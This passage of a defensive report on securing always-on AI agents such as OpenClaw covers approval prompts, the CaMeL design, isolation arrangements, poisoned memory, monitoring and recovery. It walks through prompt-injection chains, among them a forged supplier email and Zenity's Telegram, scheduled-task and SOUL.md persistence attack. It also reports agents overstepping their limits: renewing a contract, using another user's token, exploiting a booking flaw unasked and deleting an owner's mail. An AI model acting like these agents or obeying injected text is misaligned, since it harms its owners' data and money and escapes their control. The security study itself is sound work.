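The owner also needs enough information to judge the request. OpenAI advises showing the proposed effect, what it would change and where any data would go. For example, asking "Send the 2024 tax return to an address you have never written to?" is much more useful than asking "Allow email?"

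A spending cap doesn't catch every action that needs approval. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices discovers that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The seller and price are within the agent's limits, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract outside the agent's task. A spending cap would allow the renewal, but a rule requiring approval for every new commitment would stop it.

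OpenClaw's maintainers describe its optional command approvals as guardrails, not a strong boundary. An approval applies to the exact request and, where possible, to the files named in it. But a running script can load other files, and the approval check doesn't cover every way it might do so.

People also stop reading requests when they get too many. McKerchar expects this to happen to someone who gets 50 a day, and Meta lists a user blindly confirming a warning among the ways its rule can fail. Neither measured the effect. Two experienced users, Brendan Long and the developer in Illuminated Computing's account, turned off Claude Code's permission prompts and relied on isolation. This suggests that constant prompts are hard to live with, but it doesn't show how often a tired owner approves something harmful.

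If an owner gets 50 requests a day and reads one in ten carefully, he has a 10 per cent chance of catching any given malicious request in that careful reading. With two requests a day, he could read them all.

IMDA and McKerchar both recommend letting the agent handle low-risk actions alone and requiring approval only for rare and irreversible ones. Owners can reduce the number of irreversible actions by changing the agent's tools. An agent that can only move messages to an archive doesn't need permission for each one, because the owner can move them back.

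Requiring approval for one action doesn't limit the agent's other actions. OpenAI points out that if an agent has already read a sensitive record, a check on outgoing messages can't undo that or stop the agent from disclosing the record by another permitted route.

### Letting fixed code decide what a stranger's text can change

Approval depends on a person's attention. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, instead uses ordinary program code to control what untrusted text can influence. It divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, a program that runs code line by line. Suppose that the owner asks CaMeL to find the supplier's latest email and move the delivery to the date given there:

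1. A planning model reads the owner's request, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the new date and moves the delivery.
2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never receives the text.
3. A second model, called the quarantined model, reads the email and returns the date. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter keeps track of the fact that the date came from an outsider. Before it changes the calendar, it checks the request against any policies the owner has set.

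If the email also contains a hidden order to send out tax returns, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only return a value. The program has no step that sends anything, and the email can't add one. The attacker can still supply a false date and, if the planning model wrote a program with several branches, may be able to influence which one runs. A policy can prevent some of the remaining attacks, for example by blocking emails that would send private data to anyone who isn't entitled to it.

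The design gives a much firmer guarantee than training a model to resist prompt injection, if the interpreter works correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the current interpreter can miss some indirect connections, so it may treat a value as trusted even though an outsider's text influenced it.

Agents also complete fewer tasks with CaMeL. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and 13.4 points across the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Separating instructions from data between agents lowered the rate by about three more points on average, and by less than one for the strongest two. Ilia Shumailov, one of the researchers, also helped design CaMeL, so the team had no obvious motive to exaggerate these losses.

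Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to write the whole program before it had any results. An ordinary agent can read an unexpected reply and take an extra step, but CaMeL can only follow steps it planned for. This is a serious handicap for an always-on agent, whose owner often can't say in advance what will arrive or what to do about it.

In the team's security tests, with 949 attacked tasks per model, the attack success rate averaged 12.9 per cent without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when each agent had it. The rate fell to zero when the agents also separated instructions from data. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might succeed. With such a model, the owner gives up some completed tasks for a guarantee against future attacks, although CaMeL made no measurable difference to the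 model's security in this test.

Ma and colleagues compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models tested. Two other systems that restrict actions from outside the model, Progent and ROPE, reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points. Progent let through 7.7 per cent of adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable. CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters in the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), because it writes longer programs.

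In spring 2026, McKerchar found that no mainstream agent, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's agent, had adopted CaMeL or similar designs. Tests published in September and October still used research versions, which is consistent with his finding but doesn't rule out a recent adoption.

An owner can still use the idea for a routine job. A short script can give the supplier's email to a model with no tools, ask for the new delivery date, check that the answer is a date within the next month, and update the calendar itself. The script can't handle any other job.

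### Arrangement D

In arrangement C, the agent has a separate machine and its own accounts. Arrangement D adds limits on its traffic and actions. The firewall lets the agent's machine contact only a proxy on another computer, and the proxy lets it reach the model provider, a calendar tool and a mail tool. The agent can't bypass the mail tool, because the tool holds the mailbox credentials. The tool sends messages to the owner and the supplier without approval, but holds a message to anyone else until the owner approves it by phone.

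Suppose the owner forwards one of his ten tax returns to the agent to ask a question about his taxes. While the return is in the agent's mailbox, the attacker sends the malicious email from a forged copy of the supplier's address. The model follows the email's instructions and tries to send out every tax document it can find.

| Arrangement | Tax returns the attacker receives |
|---|---|
| A. Personal laptop, personal accounts | 10 |
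| B. Separate machine, the same personal accounts | 4 |
| C. Separate machine, the agent's own accounts | 1 |
| D. As C, with limits on traffic and actions | 0, unless the owner approves the message |

In D, the agent finds the same tax return as in C. It can't upload the file to the attacker's website because the proxy blocks the connection. When it tries email instead, the mail tool holds the message and the owner receives a request to approve sending his tax return to a stranger. He will probably refuse, especially if he gets only a few requests a week.

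If the attacker had broken into the supplier's mailbox instead of forging the address, the return would have gone out without any request for approval, because the supplier is a permitted recipient. The owner can prevent this by having the tool send the supplier only a standard confirmation with a delivery number and a date. The agent could still move the delivery to the wrong day, because the owner lets it change delivery dates without asking him.

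## How is a breach noticed, and how is the agent rebuilt?

Even in arrangement D, a hijacked agent can move a delivery to the wrong day, and the owner may never learn that an attacker was responsible. An owner who assumes a breach will happen needs ways to notice it and a plan for getting back to an agent he can trust. Restarting the agent is not enough, because it reloads its memory, schedules and skills, which the attacker may have changed.

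### How one injection outlasts its session

Suppose an attacker uses an email to trick the agent into saving a note that invoices also go to "the accountant's new address", which belongs to the attacker. Even if the owner deletes the email the same day, the note stays in a plain text file among dozens of genuine ones, and the agent treats it as a fact about its owner in later sessions.

An attacker can also leave behind new scheduled jobs, altered tasks and permanently approved tools, as well as the OAuth approvals mentioned earlier, according to Microsoft's researchers. A malicious skill also stays until somebody removes it. MITRE (2026) describes a demonstration by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, in which a malicious web page tricked the model into running a script that planted the attacker's instructions in the system prompts of future sessions.

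Checking each new note separately may not reveal the attack. In IMDA's example, two harmless-looking notes together lead the agent to send financial data to an outside backup. Those notes could arrive weeks apart in different emails. The leak happens only when the agent next prepares a report, and by then the owner may have forgotten both emails.

Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* shows how an attacker can use several of these places together. An employee's agent processes a document with hidden instructions and connects itself to a Telegram bot that the attacker had set up. Through the bot's chat, the attacker tells the agent to create a scheduled task in Windows that runs every two minutes and rewrites SOUL.md, the file that describes the agent's character and limits. The new text makes the agent fetch further instructions from the attacker's server. If the owner removed the bot, the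 altered file would remain, and if he repaired the file, the scheduled task would alter it again within two minutes.

Researchers at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, kept the wording of the injection secret, so outsiders cannot check how often it works. The later steps are easier to believe because they use only ordinary features of OpenClaw and Windows.

### *Your Agent, Their Asset*

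*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, April 2026) measured how much poisoned state changes an agent's behaviour. The researchers ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini with access to a live Gmail account, the payment service Stripe and local files. Stripe was in test mode, so no real money moved, and all emails went to addresses the researchers controlled.

They divide persistent state into knowledge (the long-term memory file), identity (the files describing the agent's character, owner and rules) and capability (skills). They poisoned each kind separately and tried to bring about twelve harmful outcomes, such as emailing a passport scan to a stranger or permanently deleting recent mail. In most tests, they planted the poisoned content in one session, then sent a request in another to trigger it. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

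In one knowledge test, researchers planted a false memory that the owner regularly issued refunds in batches. When a later message asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent refunded customers without checking. In an identity test, they listed an attacker's web address as the owner's backup location, and the agent uploaded its keys there when asked to back up its settings. One poisoned skill looked up internet addresses as promised while a hidden command deleted the agent's whole workspace.

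The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over five runs:

| State | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.0 | 25.0 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 24.6 |
| Poisoned knowledge | 44.2 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 89.2 | 74.4 |
| Poisoned identity | 33.1 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 85.4 | 64.3 |
| Poisoned skills | 55.4 | 57.7 | 71.5 | 88.5 | 68.3 |

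Opus 4.6 resisted best, but its average for skills combines two very different results. Attacks succeeded 3.3 per cent of the time when the malicious part of a skill was text that the model had to read, but every time when it was a script, because the computer ran the code without the model inspecting it. A newer model might refuse more of the malicious text, but that wouldn't stop scripts that run without the model reading them.

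The researchers sent the poisoning messages through Telegram, where the agent expects its owner's orders, and chose later requests to fit what they had planted. The results therefore describe what happens once an attacker has planted something. A malicious email would probably succeed in planting something less often than these messages did, but the results don't measure how often.

Wang and colleagues also tried to protect the memory and identity files by instructing the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing them. On average, this cut the success rate of attempts to plant content in the files from 87 to 5 per cent, but it also cut the rate for legitimate updates from 100 to about 6 per cent. The researchers conclude that the instruction effectively stops the agent from learning. That is too pessimistic if the owner is willing to approve updates, though he would have to keep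 reading them.

### Logs and files

The agent's log is the obvious place to look for signs of a breach, but IMDA warns that OpenClaw by default keeps it in a temporary folder, which the computer clears at every restart. Rebooting a misbehaving Mac mini may therefore destroy the best record of what happened. IMDA recommends a permanent folder. Keeping a copy on another machine also preserves the log if an attacker deletes the original. An attacker who controls the agent's machine can still stop sending copies or send false ones, so the owner should investigate if new entries suddenly stop arriving.

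A log on the agent's machine also doesn't record requests that a thief makes from another machine with a stolen token. Those requests appear only in the service's own records, such as the list of recent logins that many mail providers offer. The owner should check these records for unfamiliar devices and countries.

Changes to the agent's memory are easy to see if the owner keeps the agent's workspace in Git, a program that records every change to a set of files. The workspace is the folder that holds the agent's memory, identity files and some of its skills, and OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* recommends a private Git repository for it. The owner can then list every line that changed since last week and, as Microsoft's researchers advise, look for new standing rules and newly trusted sources. The owner should also keep a copy that the agent can't alter, because a hijacked agent with write access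 could rewrite the Git history.

This check does not cover the configuration, credentials and transcripts, which are outside the workspace. In Zenity's demonstration, the altered SOUL.md would have appeared in the list of changes, but the new Telegram connection and the scheduled task would not. Someone who reads only the memory files might repair them and assume the attack was over.

### Destinations, spending and decoys

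If the agent's traffic passes through a proxy with an allowlist, a refused connection is a good warning sign, because normal work should rarely cause one. But the proxy won't raise an alarm when stolen data leaves through a permitted service such as email. Microsoft's researchers suggest watching for agents that start download tools or open new ports. Running commands is normal on OpenClaw, so they recommend concentrating on those that touch stored credentials, install software or contact unusual destinations.

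A model provider's alert that spending is above its usual level can reveal an agent stuck in a loop or a stranger using the agent's key. It is unlikely to reveal a theft of documents, because reading them adds little to spending. If four tax returns come to 40,000 tokens, reading them costs about 40 cents at the earlier illustrative price of $10 per million tokens.

A decoy credential, also called a honeytoken or canary token, is a key that no legitimate program has any reason to use. The owner puts one on the agent's machine, in a file with a tempting name such as "cloud-backup-keys". The key belongs to a real account that has no permissions, and any attempt to log in with it triggers an alert. Some companies provide these decoys free. The alert must go to an address that the agent can't read, or a hijacked agent could delete it.

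Decoy keys can catch a malicious skill that copies every key it finds, but only if someone later tries the stolen keys. They miss an attacker who recognises the decoy, or who needs only the access the agent already has. The alarm can also go off without any attacker. In Anthropic's trials, Opus 4.6 found another user's access token and used it to finish a job. If an agent does the same with a decoy, the alarm is still useful, because the owner learns that the agent uses credentials it wasn't given.

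### Misuse that looks like normal work

Attackers who use the agent's own tokens are hard to spot because, as Microsoft's researchers warn, the attackers' activity often resembles legitimate automation. In the refund test, a log would show a request to issue the usual refunds and then the agent issuing them. The false memory that made the request look routine might have been stored weeks earlier.

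A stricter monitoring program catches more of this misuse but raises more false alarms. To use invented figures, if an agent takes 200 actions a day and the program wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, it raises 730 false alarms a year. If an attacker has the agent take ten harmful actions that year and the program flags nine, only about one alarm in 82 is real, and most owners will have stopped reading the alarms long before a real one arrives. Decoys and refused connections are more useful to someone without security staff because they should produce far fewer alarms.

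For the rest, the owner can compare the agent's work with something the agent doesn't control. He can check refunds against the bank statement, or occasionally ask the supplier what delivery date it has. He can also look through the agent's sent mail each week, which takes a few minutes. These checks find harm only after it has happened, but they can stop it from continuing for months.

### The recovery steps in order

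In an emergency, people often take the right steps in the wrong order. solomonneas.dev's *Agent Incident Runbook*, one practitioner's guide, describes people who read the logs while the agent is still running, replace a token but leave the old one in a settings file, or restore data before saving any evidence. The following order avoids these mistakes:

1. **Stop the agent and disconnect its machine.** An order in the chat depends on the hijacked model obeying it. The owner should instead unplug the network cable and turn off Wi-Fi, or block all traffic in the hosting company's firewall except his own connection, and then stop the gateway. If he stopped only the gateway, a program like Zenity's scheduled task would keep running. He should not restart the machine yet, because that may erase the log.
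2. **Revoke its tokens from a clean device.** Disconnecting the machine does not stop a thief who has already copied the tokens to another computer. The owner should use a device the agent could never reach, since an attacker might be recording what he types on the agent's machine. He should start with the agent's mailbox, which can reset other passwords, and continue with anything that can spend money. OpenClaw's list of the places where it stores credentials is a useful checklist.
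3. **Preserve the evidence.** The logs and transcripts can show when the attack began, whose messages the agent disclosed and which backups predate it. Tencent Cloud's *OpenClaw Server Security Incident Response and Handling* recommends a snapshot of the server's disk, and tells owners who run the agent in a container to stop the container without deleting it. OpenClaw's backup command is no substitute for a snapshot, because OpenClaw leaves some completed transcripts and logs out of the archive.
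4. **Build a fresh host.** The owner can't be sure of finding every change an attacker made, so erasing is safer than cleaning. On a Mac mini, he should erase the disk and reinstall macOS. IMDA recommends rebuilding a cloud server from a clean image instead of simply restarting it. The firewall and proxy rules should be in place before the agent is.
5. **Issue new credentials.** They should go only to the new host. If the owner puts them on the old machine, an attacker who is still there can copy them too. This is also a good time to leave out any permission that the logs show the agent never used.
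6. **Restore only reviewed state.** The owner reads the memory and identity files line by line, enters the schedules again by hand and downloads the skills he still trusts from their original source.
7. **Check the connected accounts before starting the agent.** The attacker may have added a mail rule that forwards copies to him, approved his own program, shared a calendar with himself, or added an SSH key to the agent's GitHub account. These changes are on other companies' servers, so a new host does not remove them.

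OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* gives a shorter sequence. The owner stops the gateway, closes it to outside connections, replaces the credentials, and then checks the logs and recent configuration changes. That may be enough if somebody learned the gateway's password but never used it. But the guide does not include setting up a new host, so it is not enough once an attacker has been able to run commands.

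The guides also differ on when to save evidence. Those from OpenClaw and Tencent Cloud put replacing credentials first, but the *Agent Incident Runbook* puts preserving evidence first. Once the machine is offline, the files on its disk will probably still be there an hour later, but a thief can use a stolen token at any moment. Revoking credentials first therefore makes sense for most owners, as long as nobody restarts the machine before the evidence is saved.

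The owner must also find and remove whatever hijacked the agent. If the malicious email is still in the inbox, the rebuilt agent may read it and obey it again. According to solomonneas.dev, the lasting fix should be a change to permissions, tools or backups, because a new line in the prompt doesn't stop an agent from repeating a destructive action.

If a token or mail rule was missed, the signs may appear only later. In an advisory on OpenClaw, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) recommends watching the agent's account for unusual logins for 30 days after recovery and checking its permissions again after 7 and 30 days. That advice is for companies, but two calendar reminders are enough at home.

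### Backups that contain the attack

An owner can back up either the workspace or OpenClaw's full state folder, which by default includes the workspace:

| | Workspace only | Full state folder |
|---|---|---|
| What it holds | Memory, identity files, standing instructions, workspace skills | All of that, plus configuration, credentials, schedules and session records |
| What a thief gets from it | Private notes | Private notes and working tokens |
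| What the owner must set up again | Configuration, logins and schedules | Much less, though WhatsApp may need linking again |
| Where the attacker's instructions may be | Notes, identity files, skills | Any of those, the configuration, schedules and old transcripts |

After a breach, the workspace is the better starting point because it contains far less to review, and its memory and identity files are plain text that the owner can read. It should contain no credentials, but the agent may have written a password into its notes, so the owner should check for credentials too.

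Some workspace files need particular care when they are restored. The workspace can include BOOT.md, a start-up checklist that the agent carries out when the gateway starts if the owner has enabled that feature. An instruction hidden there would take effect before the owner typed anything. Workspace skills take precedence over other skills with the same name. If the owner reinstalls a trusted calendar skill but restores a malicious workspace skill called "calendar", the agent will use the malicious one.

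OpenClaw's backup commands can't find such problems. Verification checks an archive's structure but does not "make untrusted content safe", according to *Backups*. Restoring an archive "is time travel", according to the command reference, because approvals also return to their earlier state. An owner who withdrew a dangerous approval last week might find it active again. Any old tokens in the archive also return, but they are harmless if the owner has revoked them with each service.

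Asking the agent to clean its own memory is a poor alternative. In the file-protection test, agents rejected nearly all changes, both good and bad, which suggests that they could not tell the two apart. The owner is better placed to judge, because he knows whether he ever registered a certain backup address or told the agent to issue refunds in batches.

How far back the backups go also matters. An owner who keeps seven daily copies and notices the attack after ten days has no copy from before it. An example in OpenClaw's documentation keeps 7 daily, 4 weekly and 12 monthly backups, which would let him go back about a year. An older copy is more likely to be clean but lacks more of the agent's genuine notes. With a Git history, he can instead start from the newest version and review only the changes made since the attack began.

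OpenClaw can make scheduled backups, but it runs them from the gateway, which needs the storage password and any encryption passphrase. A hijacked agent that can read these secrets may be able to copy, delete or replace the backups. Having another computer log in to the agent's machine and fetch the backups is safer, because the agent then never holds a password for the place where they are stored. Snapshots in the hosting company's account give similar protection.

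### Rebuilding on a schedule or on suspicion

Microsoft's researchers recommend reinstalling the agent regularly and also rebuilding it immediately if it behaves strangely. Rebuilding on suspicion removes the attacker as soon as the owner notices something, but an attack that nobody notices can continue indefinitely. A scheduled rebuild, such as one on the first of every month, also removes malware that nobody noticed. With that schedule, malware installed at a random time would stay on the machine for about 15 days on average, and at most 31.

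The benefit of a monthly rebuild depends on what the owner copies to the new machine. If he restores the whole state folder without reading it, the rebuild removes programs hidden elsewhere on the disk but keeps any poisoned notes, schedules and skills. He also needs to replace the access tokens, because a thief who copied them can keep using them after the rebuild.

A scheduled rebuild is also practice for an emergency one. It shows in advance whether the backup works and whether the owner has written down all the settings. At two hours a month, however, rebuilding takes 24 hours a year, and the agent is out of service each time. A script that builds the machine can do most of the work, but it can't review the memory files.

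Neither Microsoft nor IMDA provides evidence on how often to rebuild. For a household agent with its own accounts and little private data, rebuilding every few months and after any serious alarm seems proportionate. An alarm from a decoy justifies an immediate rebuild even if the owner finds nothing else wrong. A single odd reply is a good reason to read the transcript, but not to rebuild.

### What a rebuild cannot undo

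Rebuilding the agent on a fresh machine does not retrieve anything it has already sent. If an attacker received four tax returns, the attacker still has them, and the owner can't change the income or the tax number in them. The owner can only make them less useful to the attacker, for example by asking the tax office and the owner's bank to watch for fraud.

Some actions in the accounts are equally final. Wang and colleagues included permanent deletion of email, which bypasses the bin and makes the messages unrecoverable without a separate copy. A bank may refuse to reverse a payment that came from the owner's account. IMDA notes that recovery may have to extend to connected services, but the owner can roll back only what those services allow.

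Other people may still be acting on what the hijacked agent told them. A customer who received new bank details from the owner's real address will pay the next invoice to the attacker even after the machine is rebuilt. The owner has to go through the agent's sent messages and warn the recipients himself, preferably by phone, because they now have good reason to distrust his email.

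## Is the protection worth what it costs in usefulness?

Isolation makes an always-on agent less useful because it limits the agent's ability to search years of mail, open the right file and act in its owner's name. An agent with an empty computer and an empty mailbox has nothing important to leak, but it also can't find last year's insurance policy. Shea-Blymyer, an expert whom Fortune (2026) interviewed, calls this trade-off the "fundamental tension" in such systems. He says that more access makes an agent both more interesting and more dangerous.

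IMDA agrees that owners have to trade safety against helpfulness. McKerchar goes further in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, expecting even adventurous organisations with deep security experience to struggle to limit OpenClaw's risks "while still retaining any productivity value". His assessment is fair for some tasks but not others.

### Which tasks survive isolation

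Two examples from OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0 show the difference. In the first, the agent watches an inbox for emails from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. The owner can get almost the same service by forwarding the school's mail to the agent's own mailbox. The agent would miss only the occasional message from an address he didn't think to include.

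In the second example, the owner's brother sends an iMessage asking which iPad the owner bought for their dad. The owner tells the agent to deal with it, and the agent finds the answer and replies. To do this, it needs access to the owner's messages and old receipts, and the ability to write as him. If it had only its own accounts, he would have to forward his receipts to it in advance and send his brother the answer himself. That would be a small nuisance twice a year, but someone who asks for such favours ten times a day would lose most of the benefit of having the agent.

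According to TechSpot, the people who still use OpenClaw mostly give it narrow jobs. The first four rows of this table are uses that TechSpot found on forums:

| Task | What it requires | On a separate machine with its own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Research and flight comparisons | Public web pages | Works, though the owner books the flight himself |
| Alerts about important mail | Messages from known senders | Works for the mail he forwards |
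| Looking after a media library | One collection of files | Works if he shares only that collection |
| Scheduled network scans | Contact with the devices it scans | Fails for a home network if the agent is on a rented server or guest Wi-Fi |
| Answering questions from old mail | The whole archive | Works only for mail he thought to forward |
| Writing to friends as the owner | His messaging account | Impossible |
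| Dealing with whatever arrives | Broad access to mail, files and accounts | Works badly |

Three of the four uses TechSpot describes remain nearly as useful with the protection in place. But TechSpot did not count users, and people who wanted an assistant that could do more may have left for other products.

Programming is harder to isolate than the table's easy cases. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains the compromises in Codex, the company's coding agent. By default, the commands Codex runs can change files only in the project folder and cannot use the network. The network restriction blocks uploads of stolen data, but also ordinary downloads of software packages. The commands can still read most files on the computer, because compilers and other tools depend on files outside the project, and a stricter limit "would break many ordinary workflows". Files containing API keys may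 therefore remain readable. Programmers could avoid this by moving the agent into a virtual machine, as Brendan Long did, but they would have to recreate their working environment there.

An agent can also misbehave with very little access. TechSpot describes an Australian man who asked his OpenClaw agent to book a morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve places months further ahead than the gym allowed, and it used the flaw to jump the queue without being asked. Running the agent on a separate machine would not have prevented this, because it needed access to the booking software to do its task.

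### Widening access one step at a time

OpenClaw's security documentation recommends starting with the smallest access that works and widening it as the owner gains confidence. Its strict starting configuration lets the agent exchange messages but not run commands or use files. The objection therefore holds at first, because the agent is little more than a chatbot. Owners then turn tools back on for the agents they trust.

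An owner can gradually give an isolated agent more to do. If he wants help with deliveries, he could begin by forwarding the supplier's notices and asking the agent to report any changes. If the reports are accurate, he can share one calendar so the agent can move the deliveries itself, and later let it send the supplier a standard confirmation. The agent then does the whole job without ever having had access to his main mailbox.

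"Confidence" is a poor guide to the next step, though. At the earlier rate of one attack a week, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, there is a 96 per cent chance of four weeks without a breach. A quiet month is therefore good evidence that the agent understands the job, but almost no evidence that it can resist an attacker. Summer Yue's trial on a small inbox went well for weeks before her agent started deleting her real mail.

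IMDA recommends basing an agent's autonomy on how sensitive the data is and how important the task is. This is a better rule than going by how long the agent has been running, because the possible damage doesn't shrink with time. A hijacked agent can forward a tax return in seconds, and that exposes far more than forwarding a month of delivery notices would. Before granting new access, the owner should work out what a hijacked agent could do with it combined with the access it already has.

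An example with invented figures can show when isolation is worthwhile. Suppose that an agent with full access saves its owner three hours a week, while an isolated one saves him two and takes him two hours a month to rebuild. He loses 76 hours a year by isolating the agent, or $1,900 if he values his time at $25 an hour. In the earlier example, isolation reduced expected losses by about $7,900 a year with the weaker model and $1,950 with the stronger one. Isolation is therefore clearly worthwhile with the weaker model, but the owner only roughly breaks even with the stronger one.

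An owner who couldn't afford to lose $20,000 should still choose isolation in that case. He can lose less time to it by adopting the most valuable restrictions first. Keeping the agent out of his main mailbox stops it from resetting his other passwords, and takes up much less than 76 hours a year. But somebody whose agent saves him ten hours a week by searching his whole archive might reasonably accept the risk, if he has thought about what the archive contains.

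### Should anyone deploy OpenClaw?

Some organisations have decided the risk is too high. Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises warned staff not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to media reports from early March 2026 cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*. This was not a national ban. A month earlier, thousands of people had attended an OpenClaw training session run by a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission. Later in March, China issued security guidance for OpenClaw's users and developers, which IMDA lists among its references.

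The OpenClaw Foundation says that many company IT departments ban persistent agents completely, and admits that few organisations use them almost a year after OpenClaw's launch. The foundation was introducing a product for companies at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise the problem. IT-Administrator's *OpenClaw Enterprise*, the German trade report that carries the statement, gives no figures.

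Microsoft's researchers think most environments may be better off without OpenClaw, and they describe running it as "a trust decision" about which machine, identities and data an organisation is willing to expose. They advise teams that still want to evaluate it to use only non-sensitive data. McKerchar similarly calls OpenClaw an interesting research project that people can run "safely" (his quotation marks) only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data.

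IMDA is more encouraging. It published its advice to support responsible experiments with autonomous agents, not to discourage their use. But it tells companies to keep the open-source version away from critical systems, and individuals to keep it away from sensitive personal data.

Microsoft and Sophos both sell security products, and TechSpot lists Microsoft's Scout among OpenClaw's rivals. That is a reason to be suspicious of their warnings, but OpenClaw's own developers also acknowledge the risks. The project's documentation says that no setup is "perfectly secure". OpenClaw supports only one trusted user, or one group of people who trust each other, per gateway, because everyone who can message an agent can use its powers. Jamieson O'Reilly, OpenClaw's security adviser, told Infosecurity Magazine that he would "by no means" give an OpenClaw agent unfettered access to his business. The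 disagreement is about how much useful work an agent can still do with the precautions in place.

For a household, whether the protection is worth the lost usefulness depends on what counts as sensitive. IMDA's definition includes financial information, passwords and anything that would cause harm or embarrassment if it became public. An owner who keeps such information from the agent could still have it compare flights, watch for school emails and move deliveries, but not do taxes. Companies have to be stricter, because one employee's agent may expose data on thousands of customers.

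McKerchar also warns companies against simply saying no. Employees who have no approved alternative become frustrated and ignore the policy, so he suggests giving them a list of safe tools and a supervised way to experiment. The United Nations University (UNU) describes one way to do this, in which people sign in with their work identity and get a ready-made workspace in about a minute, without installing anything. Each user needs a separate workspace because OpenClaw by default puts all conversations into one shared context, where one user could see another's files and API keys.

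### What OpenClaw's users advise

The study by Akhond and colleagues at York University in Toronto gives a broader view of what users worry about. The researchers collected posts from 13 Reddit forums between January and July 2026. Two language models, run separately, both identified 1,218 of the posts as being about security. People then read these and kept the 162 that described a concrete concern. The researchers also kept 180 of the 358 issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's GitHub repository.

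They matched the problems to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and counted 521 instances of 59 types. Access control failures made up 35 per cent, exposure of sensitive data 18 per cent and injection 17 per cent. One post could count several times, and the researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit the problems it described, so 521 is not a count of proven vulnerabilities.

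The study's 543 suggestions came from 315 of the comments under the Reddit posts:

| Type of suggestion | Share |
|---|---|
| Limit what the agent can access | 27% |
| Isolate it | 17% |
| Monitor and audit it | 14% |
| Check skills and plugins | 12% |
| Protect credentials | 10% |
| Require human approval | 10% |
| Limit network exposure | 10% |

One commenter said never to run the agent "on bare metal" and recommended a Docker container with read-only permissions. But more suggestions were about what the agent can access than where it runs, which fits the case for separate accounts.

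The percentages are shares of advice, not of what owners do, and people may repeat a suggestion because it is easy to remember. The researchers may also have missed many posts. They checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none about security, but at 95 per cent confidence, up to 1.5 per cent of the rejected posts could still be relevant. That would be roughly 350 posts, more than twice as many as they kept. They therefore describe their counts as lower bounds.

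Akhond and colleagues conclude that users often have to make up for weak or missing safeguards in the software. They want developers to build these protections in and turn them on by default.

### The defaults in OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw 2.0 only partly meets that demand, because its sandbox is still off by default. Its installer now blocks network installations that would leave OpenClaw accessible without authentication, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026). TechSpot reports that the new version keeps requested credentials out of the chat history and the model's input. One-time approvals also expire if an automated task starts behaving differently.

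The new installer also makes it more tempting to run the agent on an everyday laptop. It searches the computer for existing ChatGPT or Claude logins, API keys and local models, and offers to use them. It will find none on a freshly erased Mac mini, so installation is easiest on the computer where the owner already keeps their accounts. This is convenient for beginners, but they are also the least likely to know that the sandbox is off.

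The project's announcement does not mention the sandbox default. Leaving the sandbox off fits the maintainers' earlier defence of running commands without approval, and it avoids confusing failures, such as a new agent that can't open a file or install a program. Developers can compromise, as OpenAI does with Codex by turning on a sandbox from the start and loosening the restrictions that would interfere most with normal work. IMDA thinks owners should accept such risks deliberately, rather than because they overlooked a default setting.

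Version 2.0 also lets several people share a live session. An owner can allow someone to read it, suggest changes, draft or take part fully. Help Net Security reports that the developers do not consider these controls a security boundary, so an owner should share a session only with people he would trust with the agent itself. The browser also keeps an unencrypted copy of part of the transcript, so if he opens the control panel on his laptop, some of the agent's private conversations will be stored there, outside the machine he set up to contain them.

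About half of all the code changes ever merged into OpenClaw went into this release. The vulnerability counts from spring 2026 are therefore for a substantially different program and can't show whether this release is safer.

### Leaving the security to someone else

Hosted agents such as ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork spare the owner most of this work. Their providers run and update the software, so the owner has no gateway to expose or server to rebuild. TechSpot estimates that hosted agents do 80 per cent of what OpenClaw does, but it doesn't explain the figure.

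Microsoft's researchers point out that security on such platforms depends mainly on which accounts and data the agent can use. An owner who connects his main mailbox to a hosted agent is close to arrangement B, in which the agent runs on a separate machine but uses his personal accounts. ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot were on Simon Willison's list of vulnerable products. Their makers can fix such flaws without the owner's help, but he still needs to limit what he connects.

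In return, he gives up control. According to TechSpot, OpenClaw's remaining advantage is that its owners also own the hardware, the model and the data. This advantage is smaller for many owners, because an OpenClaw agent that uses Claude or GPT already sends their emails to an outside company. They can avoid that only by running the model on their own computers.

People who want to keep control can look for versions with stronger built-in isolation. IMDA mentions Nvidia's NemoClaw as a more secure version of OpenClaw but warns that safeguards for agents are still immature. Companies can also try OpenClaw Enterprise, which OpenAI started and then handed to the OpenClaw Foundation. It separates trusted from untrusted work and adds central permissions and auditing. The foundation considers it suitable for internal pilots and plans to release version 1.0 before the end of 2026.

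AWS, Amazon's cloud company, takes a different approach to preserving usefulness. Its free sandbox, described in Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), passes an agent's commands, tool calls and network traffic through checkpoints that allow only what a rule permits. The checkpoints share a history of the agent's actions, so a rule can depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, an agent might browse the web freely until it reads a file of customer data, after which the sandbox blocks its outgoing web requests.

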